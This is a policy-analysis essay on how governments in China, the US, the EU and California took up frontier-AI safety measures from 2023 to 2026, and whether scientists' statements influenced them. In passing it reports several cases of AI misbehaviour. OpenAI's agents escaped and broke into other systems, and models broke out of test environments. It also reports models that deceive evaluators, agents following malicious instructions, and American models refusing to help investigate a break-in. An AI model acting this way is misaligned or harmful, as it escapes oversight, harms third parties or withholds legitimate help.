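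Incident reporting has advanced more. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. This requirement would probably cover a Chinese company whose systems an AI agent had broken into. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would have to report losing control of it. TC260 has also issued voluntary guidelines on AI emergencies. They set out four levels of severity and categories for content, data and cyber incidents, but mention frontier risks only briefly.

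### Political content and extreme risk

The filing system mainly controls content. Its checklist, a TC260 document from February 2024 that later became a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

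The same document advised providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. It therefore covers both political content and extreme risk, but it sets a test and a pass mark only for the 31 listed risks. A company must show that its model gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions, though it doesn't have to measure how much the model would help someone trying to make a virus.

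Companies respond to what regulators check. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese models align more closely with Communist Party ideology with each new release, and that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. CNAS wants the US government to treat Chinese AI as a security threat, and the second finding concerns only one developer. Still, one would expect this pattern when the state enforces rules on content but only gives advice on misuse.

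Some tools could serve both purposes. An inspector who can suspend a service over a banned political answer could use the same power against a model that helps hackers, if the government decided to test for that. By late October 2026, China had also introduced export controls on AI, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In July, when such controls were still under discussion, Arcesati couldn't tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing technology to foreigners.

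### Who tests the models?

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as China's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed several of the Dialogues' statements, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

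CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents China abroad and hosts discussions, but it has no legal power to examine models. CAICT runs the closest thing China has to a national testing programme, which it has widened to include frontier risks. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July and promised certificates and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects its model to do badly can stay out.

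Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that in both China and the United States, the people who know how to test frontier models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack those skills. China has legal powers that the British AI Security Institute lacks, but the Cyberspace Administration of China built them up by regulating websites and apps.

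### What Chinese companies have promised and done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that CAICT helps run. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about risks. They set no thresholds at which they would stop or delay a model, so these were not if-then commitments.

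AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek did not sign the second version. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then.

The best Chinese example of a safety framework is the one Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia and published that same month. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, but the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework and tests are close to what the 2024 paper described, though the laboratory isn't one of the large commercial developers.

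Zhipu, now called Z.ai, acted more cautiously in August 2026 than its record suggested it would. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its new model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good at hacking as the leading American models, and the company delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Four months earlier, the scientists in London had asked for this kind of delay for open-weight models. Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist had each signed a statement from one of the earlier Dialogues.

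Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company also admitted it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software but doesn't make the model safer. But openness can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's previous model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models refused to help.

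### China's score

| Demand in the 2024 paper | Nearest Chinese measure | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | The CAC's powers over public AI services | Binding and in force, but older than the paper |
| Incident reporting | Cybersecurity incident rules | Binding and in force; partial |
| Registration | Filing of public AI services | Binding and in force; partial, and older than the paper |
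| Outside auditors with deep access | CAICT's tests | Voluntary; partial |
| Power to license and halt | Approval and suspension of public services, but not of development | Binding and in force; partial, and older than the paper |
| Security against state hackers | General duties under the Cybersecurity Law | Binding and in force; partial, and older than the paper |
| If-then commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Voluntary; partial |

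China has taken no action specific to frontier AI on the other five demands: whistleblower protection, monitoring of supercomputer use, safety cases, liability and the one-third share of research spending.

The only binding measure added since the paper is the rule on reporting incidents, which the government wrote for cybersecurity in general.

### Did the scientists influence Beijing?

Several passages in official Chinese texts resemble the scientists' statements, but most have an earlier official parallel too.

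| Official text in 2026 | Similar demand or warning from the scientists | Earlier official parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Xi: early warning and emergency response | Venice, 2024: agreements for AI emergencies | July 2023, at the UN: "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" |
| Xi: AI "always under human control" | Beijing, 2024: red line on AI that seeks power | July 2023, at the UN: people must be able to "press the stop button" |
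| Framework 3.0: models that deceive evaluators | Shanghai, 2025: models that undermine their creators' control | February 2024 standard: AI that might deceive people |
| Framework 3.0: self-improvement that outruns control | Beijing, 2024: red line on autonomous self-improvement | February 2024 standard: AI that might modify itself |

China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, made the July 2023 remarks three months before the first version of the paper, so the paper cannot be the origin of the language about human control and early warning. The February 2024 standard is harder to interpret. It came before the Beijing meeting but after the paper and the Ditchley Park meeting, so its drafters could have known about the paper and what was said at Ditchley Park.

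According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the frameworks to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government published days before the scientists' paper. The third version's section on loss of control repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word.

The overlap in personnel is stronger evidence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, TC260's new working group on AI safety first met in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT. Zhou had attended the Shanghai Dialogue, and Wei had signed its statement. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Six months later, TC260 published a framework with stronger warnings than any of its earlier ones. This is suggestive, but the working group's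 published priorities for 2026 were more ordinary, such as securing agents and grading AI applications.

Xue's case also suggests that advisers may matter more than statements. "Agile governance" was one of eight principles his national committee published in 2019, and it is a guiding principle of the 2026 framework. If he did influence that document, his influence began well before he signed anything about extreme risks.

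An institution doesn't necessarily adopt recommendations that one of its members has signed. A few months after Wei signed in Shanghai, CAICT published a report in which it acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported the ranking without naming CAICT.

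There are at least three other explanations for the change in official language:

- **Existing regulation.** Chinese law on disasters and cybersecurity has long combined monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials may simply have extended a familiar system to AI.
- **Foreign policy.** Xi used his speech to promote a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show that they share international concerns. Anthropic's Mythos model also helped put safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.
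- **Incidents.** OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became so popular in early 2026 that several Chinese agencies issued security warnings and began writing standards for agents.

Incidents best explain the new material on agents, because the drafters cited reported incidents and tests as their evidence. Foreign policy explains the timing of Xi's speech better than it explains the technical detail in the framework. The scientists probably helped officials understand what the incidents meant, but no public document shows an official adopting a measure because of one of their statements.

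### How much has China moved?

In 2023 Chinese officials spoke about human control of AI in general terms. By 2026 the president had publicly warned about losing that control, the national standards committee had described how models evade tests, and a leading developer had delayed a release over hacking risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more pre-release testing of models' abilities and stricter rules on what companies may release. Chinese leaders now discuss these dangers often, which suggests that they do not dismiss them.

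Sceptics can point to the limited requirements China places on companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the 2025 version, found that academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy and that the CAC was in no hurry to write new binding rules. Lu said in July 2026 that China still imposed only "modest requirements" on the underlying models. Concordia's own monitoring found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

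The sceptics are right so far about legal duties, but non-binding guidance can still carry weight in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the 2025 framework might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The February 2024 checklist was formally a technical document, yet companies had to satisfy it to get a chatbot approved. If the CAC added tests for deception or help with weapons to that checklist, with a pass mark like the one for political content, those tests could bind every company that offers a public chatbot in China without a new law. Models that companies keep for their own use would still be exempt.

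## What did governments undo in 2025, and what has come back?

In 2025, American and European governments cut back AI safety measures while Chinese officials added to their warnings about frontier AI. The United States ended compulsory reports on large models and computing clusters, a measure that had been partly working, and the EU began to postpone rules it had already passed. Most of the other measures lost were plans that had not yet taken effect. By December 2026, the US government was asking to test models before release, and the newest bills in Congress left stronger state laws in place, but nobody had restored the compulsory reports.

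### The first week of the Trump administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered agencies to find and undo anything they had done under the revoked order that hindered American "dominance" in AI.

The order's revocation set back two of the scientists' demands, registration of frontier models and monitoring of supercomputers. The Biden White House had announced in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report safety test results, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year, but the quarterly reporting schedule was still a draft when the order was revoked. No model released before then is publicly known to have passed the order's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the reports on models probably dealt mostly with planned training. The loss of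 the reports on supercomputers mattered more, because no other law requires them.

The White House said that Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and threatened American leadership. That is a weak objection to the safety reports the order required, which would have affected only a few companies. But the reporting requirement ended along with the rest of the order, which was very long and also covered discrimination, workers' rights and immigration. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, partly because of its "Radical Leftwing ideas".

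In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a security rule that the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The rule would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models, and set security standards for many of the foreign data centres using the chips. The department argued that the rule would stifle innovation and offend friendly countries by ranking them in a second tier. On the adoption scale, the rule was enacted but not yet in force.

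### Paris

The third AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, focused more on investment, jobs and energy than on extreme risk. Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This suspicion is reasonable, and supporters of regulation share it when they complain about companies writing their own rules.

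About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government, whose reason was almost the opposite of Vance's, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

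The Paris summit in February 2025 set back scientists' demand for institutions that could bring about international agreements, though these institutions were still only a plan. Governments also came to Paris without the risk thresholds they had promised at Seoul to work on. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, but their signatures would have changed little, because it put no limits on frontier developers. The American position had not softened a year later, when the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the next summit, in New Delhi, that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

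### Eight attempts to settle who makes the rules

Republicans in Congress and the White House then turned to the states, which had begun writing the laws that Washington would not.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws about frontier AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1, on 1 July |
| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Federal override | Congressional leaders dropped it |
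| 11 December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Federal lawsuits; possible loss of broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress should bar states from regulating AI development | Recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Three-year override, with federal rules in exchange | Draft; FRONTIER Act followed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower override | Introduced, then revised |
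| September 2026 | Senate draft | Federal override | Talks stalled |
| November–December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act | Stronger state laws survive | Proposed |

The House moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which the state passed a few months later. The moratorium failed because many Republicans also opposed it. Republican governors and attorneys general objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. The moratorium would also have replaced state AI laws "with essentially nothing", as Bullock wrote.

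The December 2025 order criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. The White House explained its argument more fully in its March framework. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers, but could not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

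This argument is serious because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and it gains nothing from reporting the same incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Bullock, who opposes a broad override, adds that state governments lack the staff and experience to run complicated technical programmes. He points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. California cannot realistically make it write a better one, but a federal department could set minimum standards.

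The Great American AI Act was the first of these proposals to offer federal safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times what its predecessor had in 2024, and fined developers up to $1 million a day. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representative Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The act would also have overridden California's law on disclosing training data.

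Bullock would have accepted replacing state duties with equivalent federal ones, but he thought the courts would read the draft bill more broadly and states would lose laws that it did not replace. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the bill turned the existing floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Industry and labour groups also opposed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

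Its sponsors retreated quickly. In July they still presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In November the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

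None of the three newest bills includes preemption, which Hashim and colleagues called a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But Democrats lead all three, and only the SAFE AI Act has a named Republican partner. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would still have overridden state laws, and the president has not withdrawn his December order. Preemption could easily return as a condition of Republican votes for a federal law.

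### Europe postpones

The EU took longer to change course. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no pause". The Commission went on to propose a pause on 19 November.

The delayed rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them until technical standards were ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states instead agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

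Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that "layers of rigid rules" were holding back European companies, especially small ones. Another reason was that the bodies writing the standards were well behind schedule, and without those standards a small company would have had to guess how to comply with the law.

The rules for high-risk uses require human oversight, so delaying them by 16 months affects the scientists' demand for limits on AI's autonomy in important roles. The rules had been enacted but hadn't yet taken effect. They have little to do with the scientists' other demands, because they regulate uses such as a bank's judging borrowers with AI much more than the training of frontier models. The same package slightly strengthened frontier oversight by having the AI Office supervise many of the systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.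 Also in 2025, the Commission withdrew its AI liability directive, which was still a proposal.

### Competition, growth, doubt and lobbying

Officials repeatedly mentioned China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Republicans had promised the revocation six months earlier, so R1 didn't cause it, but the release helps explain why so few people in Washington defended the old policy afterwards. Concern about growth mattered more in Europe. It had few leading AI companies, and a widely read report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed regulation for part of its economic weakness.

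Some officials also thought the scientists had been wrong about the danger. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were reaching similar levels of ability, whereas people worried about a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and pull far ahead of the others. That was a fair reading of the public evidence about competition that summer, but the similarity between models was weaker evidence about safety, because equally capable models can all be dangerous.

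Companies also pushed for less regulation. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, and that summer the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose restrictive AI legislation. Despite its money and access, the industry lost the Senate vote on the moratorium 99–1.

### What survived

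Of these measures, laws survived best. Trump could revoke Biden's order in a day because it was only an executive order, but he needed Congress or a court to remove SB 53. That law took effect on schedule, three weeks after he signed his order against state AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after that order, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI legislation.

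The states did lower their ambitions. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that legislators came back with more targeted bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. Levy attributes that caution to the governors' worries about burdening the industry, so Trump's order may have had little to do with it. New York, for example, abandoned a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

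The delay did not cover the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force when the Commission proposed it. The main excuse for the delay, that the high-risk rules lacked practical guidance, also didn't apply to these duties, because the Code of Practice gave developers that guidance.

Government testing survived in Britain and the United States, though the institutes responsible for it dropped "safety" from their names. The testing was cheap and voluntary, and officials who disliked regulation could still defend it on national security grounds. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was otherwise a programme for faster development, Trump directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

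### The turn of 2026

According to Bullock, the administration's attitude began to change markedly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. They even considered requiring licenses for AI, as for new medicines.

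Trump backed away from a proposed order on AI safety shortly before he signed order 14409 on 2 June (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Order 14409 set up the voluntary reviews and a clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and operators of hospitals and power networks could find and repair software flaws. Ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Bullock objected that officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised with powers meant for other purposes, without due process for the company.

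OpenAI's disclosures about its escaped agents in July, and further incidents over the summer, kept the subject in the news. By autumn the companies had signed the White House accord and members of both parties were sponsoring safety bills. By November 2026 Jacobs had cited real examples of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" as a reason for her bill. Vance had treated such dangers as speculation in February 2025.

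### Do the voluntary reviews replace the compulsory reports?

Testing by Biden's safety institute was voluntary, but the reports under Executive Order 14110 were mandatory, so Cameron is only partly right to describe Biden's approach as voluntary too.

| | Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Order 14409 (since June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | Yes; wilful refusal was a crime under the Defense Production Act | No |
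| Which models? | Those above a published compute threshold | Those that meet a secret standard for hacking ability |
| When does the government learn of a model? | When the company plans to train it | When the developer asks for a review, usually close to release |
| What does it get? | Written reports, including test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Computing clusters | Owners must report them | Nothing |
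| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The 2026 reviews are probably better than Biden's order for a model that is good at hacking. NSA experts who can use the model themselves will learn more than they would from a company's summary of its own tests, and the clearinghouse may help defenders repair their software. The scientists wanted outsiders to examine models directly, which Biden's order did not require.

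For most other purposes the new arrangement is worse. Suppose a company trains a model on DNA sequences with 5 × 10²³ operations, and the model is useful for designing viruses. The 2023 order would have required the company to tell the government about its training plans, security and test results, because the threshold for biological models was 10²³ operations. The 2026 order would not cover the model because it can't hack, and the state laws would not cover it because it was trained with far too little computation. A company that built a very large computing cluster without reporting it would also have broken the 2023 order, but would break no federal AI rule today.

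State laws fill some of the gap, for instance by requiring incident reports, which Biden's order did not require. The federal government has better access to a few models than it had in 2024, but it no longer has a legal right to know which others are coming. A new president could revoke the 2026 order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

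## Did the scientists' statements cause any of the uptake?

In April 2026, scientists at the London Dialogue asked AI developers to give trusted defenders early access to their best hacking models. In June, President Trump's order 14409 arranged something similar for operators of critical infrastructure. The scientists may have influenced the order, but Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, and that news could have prompted both the recommendation and the order. A law can also match a recommendation because both borrow from an older proposal, or because officials chose the measure before the scientists wrote anything.

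The best evidence of influence concerns documents that scientists helped governments to write. Very little of it leads back to the 2024 paper.

### Four tests and a method

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

- Did the statement come before officials settled on the measure?
- Does the law cite the statement or reuse its distinctive wording?
- Did people who signed the statement help to draft the measure?
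- Would officials probably have done the same thing without it?

Political scientists often investigate single cases like these by process tracing. They write out the chain of events, for example from an open letter to a minister's speech to a draft bill to a law. For each link, they look for evidence that would probably exist if the earlier event helped cause the later one, and probably wouldn't otherwise.

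An unusual phrase shared by a statement and a law is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared rule that is common in other laws. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a statement influenced a law. She expects the law to require incident reporting 90% of the time if the statement influenced it and 60% of the time if it didn't, since many laws on dangerous products have such a rule. Finding the rule raises her estimate only from 50% to 60%. Suppose she instead finds an unusual phrase from the statement, which she expects 30% of the time with influence and 1% without. Her estimate then rises from 50% to 97%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results is realistic.

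A long causal chain needs good evidence for every link. Someone who is 80% sure of each of four independent links should be only about 41% sure of all four.

### The 2024 paper came late

Bengio and colleagues published the first version of their paper in late October 2023. President Biden signed his executive order on AI days later, but the White House had announced in July that it was working on one, so the paper can't have prompted the order. The paper also came too late to explain the Bletchley summit, which the British government had announced in June. Anthropic had published its first safety framework in September, before the scientists asked companies for if-then commitments.

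The *Science* version probably came too late to shape the Seoul commitments. In the University of Oxford release, co-author Philip Torr said it was time to go from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments the next day, but they must have negotiated the text beforehand. The October version could have influenced those negotiations, though no public document shows that it did.

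In some cases, government action influenced the scientists' statements. Bengio and colleagues raised their demands in the 2024 version of their paper partly because governments had begun to act. They cited Biden's order and the EU's AI Act when they warned governments not to stop at voluntary or vaguely specified tests shortly before release.

Many of the demands were also older than the paper. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, one of its authors, had joined Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in proposing a national registry of large models. The scientists cited *Frontier AI regulation*, published the same month, for measures in proportion to the risk. That paper discussed registration, reporting and licensing, and its authors included Hadfield and staff of several AI companies. The idea of checking models for specific dangerous abilities came from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*,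 which Bengio and others published in May 2023. The scientists drew on 2010 guidance from Europe's air traffic organisation for safety cases.

A paper that collects existing proposals can still influence policy, because a minister is more likely to read something signed by three Turing Award winners than a specialist's report. But when a law contains one of these proposals, the drafters could have taken it from any of several sources.

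### From one sentence to Bletchley

The timing is consistent with the one-sentence statement on extinction having influenced the British government. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it on 30 May 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded publicly the next day, saying that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the statement as a reason to take the risk seriously.

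Eight days is a short time to conceive an international summit, and Sunak already had reasons to hold one. In April, his government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce. On 24 May, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint announcement had mentioned existential threats. He also wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation, which would have given the country a prominent role after leaving the EU.

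The idea of a summit was already circulating too. On 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act had answered the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked the American and European presidents to convene world leaders. Their reply is good evidence that the letter reached legislators, but weaker evidence that it influenced what they did next, because ChatGPT had already forced them to reconsider how the Act should treat general-purpose models.

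The statements probably made it easier for Sunak to put extreme risk at the centre of the Bletchley agenda. In March 2023, his government had published a policy paper on AI that proposed no new law and relied on existing regulators. By November, delegates from 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States, had signed a declaration that mentioned potentially catastrophic harm. A summit on AI would have been likely anyway, but it would have been less likely to focus on extreme risks if prominent scientists had not said those risks were real.

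### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak also proposed a panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the report and chose Bengio to lead it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, including seven of the 2024 paper's 25 authors, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel.

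This is strong evidence that signatories gained an official role, but weaker evidence that governments adopted what the signatories wanted, because the report's writers assess research and do not recommend policies. For example, Bengio can't use the report to call for licences.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, called it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy but argued that AI still has no established process for forming scientific consensus. He counted the 2024 paper among statements by "smaller coalitions of experts", a fair description, since the 25 people who wrote it chose one another. He wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to organise something broader. A government that dislikes the 2024 paper's recommendations can find eminent scientists who disagree with them, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award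 with Bengio and Hinton.

### Bengio and the European Code

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its Code of Practice. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce systemic risks. Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance of those risks.

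The Code clearly meets the test of participation because one of the scientists helped write it. It also includes measures he and his co-authors had asked for, such as outside evaluators and a written explanation of why a model's risks are acceptable.

It is much harder to say what he changed. The AI Act, which legislators had agreed on in December 2023, already contained the main duties. The experts could make those duties more specific but couldn't add new ones. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the process, and AI companies had separate workshops with the chairs. The published drafts do not show who proposed which sentence.

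Bengio's appointment may also have had little to do with the statements he signed. He is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and was already leading the international report, so the Commission might well have chosen him even if he had never signed a letter. The same problem arises in every case where a signatory later advised a government, because the scientist may have influenced the government even if the statement did not.

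### The paper trail in California

SB 53 has the best-documented link between scientists and a law on frontier AI. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53). He then asked three academics to supply that analysis and help the state write what the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) called "workable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

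Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had finished its report. An early version of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex (2025), was only a statement of intent saying that the eventual law might include the group's findings. The group published a draft in March, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. Wiener's office then changed the bill to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

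The legislature confirms the connection in its opening findings, where it credits the group by name and reuses several of its sentences (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Subject | California Report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing are key instruments" | "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments" |
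| Incidents | Reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI" | Nearly identical |
| Extreme risks | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" |
| Choosing a threshold | When a quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it | Early determination, simplicity and "external verifiability" |

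The last row is particularly good evidence. Many people might independently propose incident reporting, but few would arrive at the same three criteria for choosing a threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues took the list in the extreme risks row from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. They said they built "directly" on that report, and they also took from it the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long for evidence. A description of the dangers therefore passed from Bengio's report into state law through a group of academics in California.

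There is almost no evidence that the 2024 paper itself caused any of the uptake. Bommasani and colleagues cited it once, for the general point that good governance depends on context. They attributed their case for incident reporting to a federal advisory committee that some of them served on. On whistleblowers, they cited the Right to Warn letter, written by current and former AI company employees.

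Dawn Song, who co-wrote the paper, was nevertheless a senior adviser, and her co-authors Bengio and Hadfield reviewed the March draft. Cuéllar and Hadfield had co-written the 2023 proposal for a model registry, but SB 53 does not create one. Nobody outside the group can tell what Song, Bengio or Hadfield changed.

### Where the scientists lost

The first row of the table also shows the limit of the group's influence. Legislators copied the sentence but removed "third-party evaluations". An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the California State Assembly. For the same reason, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and limited some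 kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

The experts were partly responsible for the last of these changes. They had advised California to start with a narrow definition of an incident so that important reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones. They also wanted officials to be able to widen the definition later, but legislators only let the state's technology department recommend changes, and only to other definitions.

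SB 53 omits another proposal, legal protection for outsiders who test AI models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this protection in a March 2024 open letter because companies' terms of service often forbid such testing. Bommasani and colleagues supported the idea.

California would probably also have passed some law on frontier AI without the group. A large majority of legislators had already voted for SB 1047, which included a compute threshold, published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but the governor vetoed it. The experts' main contribution was an approach that he would accept. When he signed the later bill, Wiener thanked him for convening the group (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, concluded that the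 group's recommendations "clearly informed" the drafting.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that SB 53 inspired the laws of New York and Illinois. It did inspire much of their final wording, but the decision to regulate did not come from California. Both states already had their own frontier bills when the California group was writing, and its members cited them.

### Other forces

Each of the rival explanations fits some measures and fails on others.

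Companies had the most visible effect on the content of SB 53. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as turning developers' existing promises into law, which limited the added burden on them. Anthropic supported the bill, and Meta called it a positive step after the signing, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Lobbying explains the law's weakness better than its existence, since several business associations still opposed the bill or wanted it amended.

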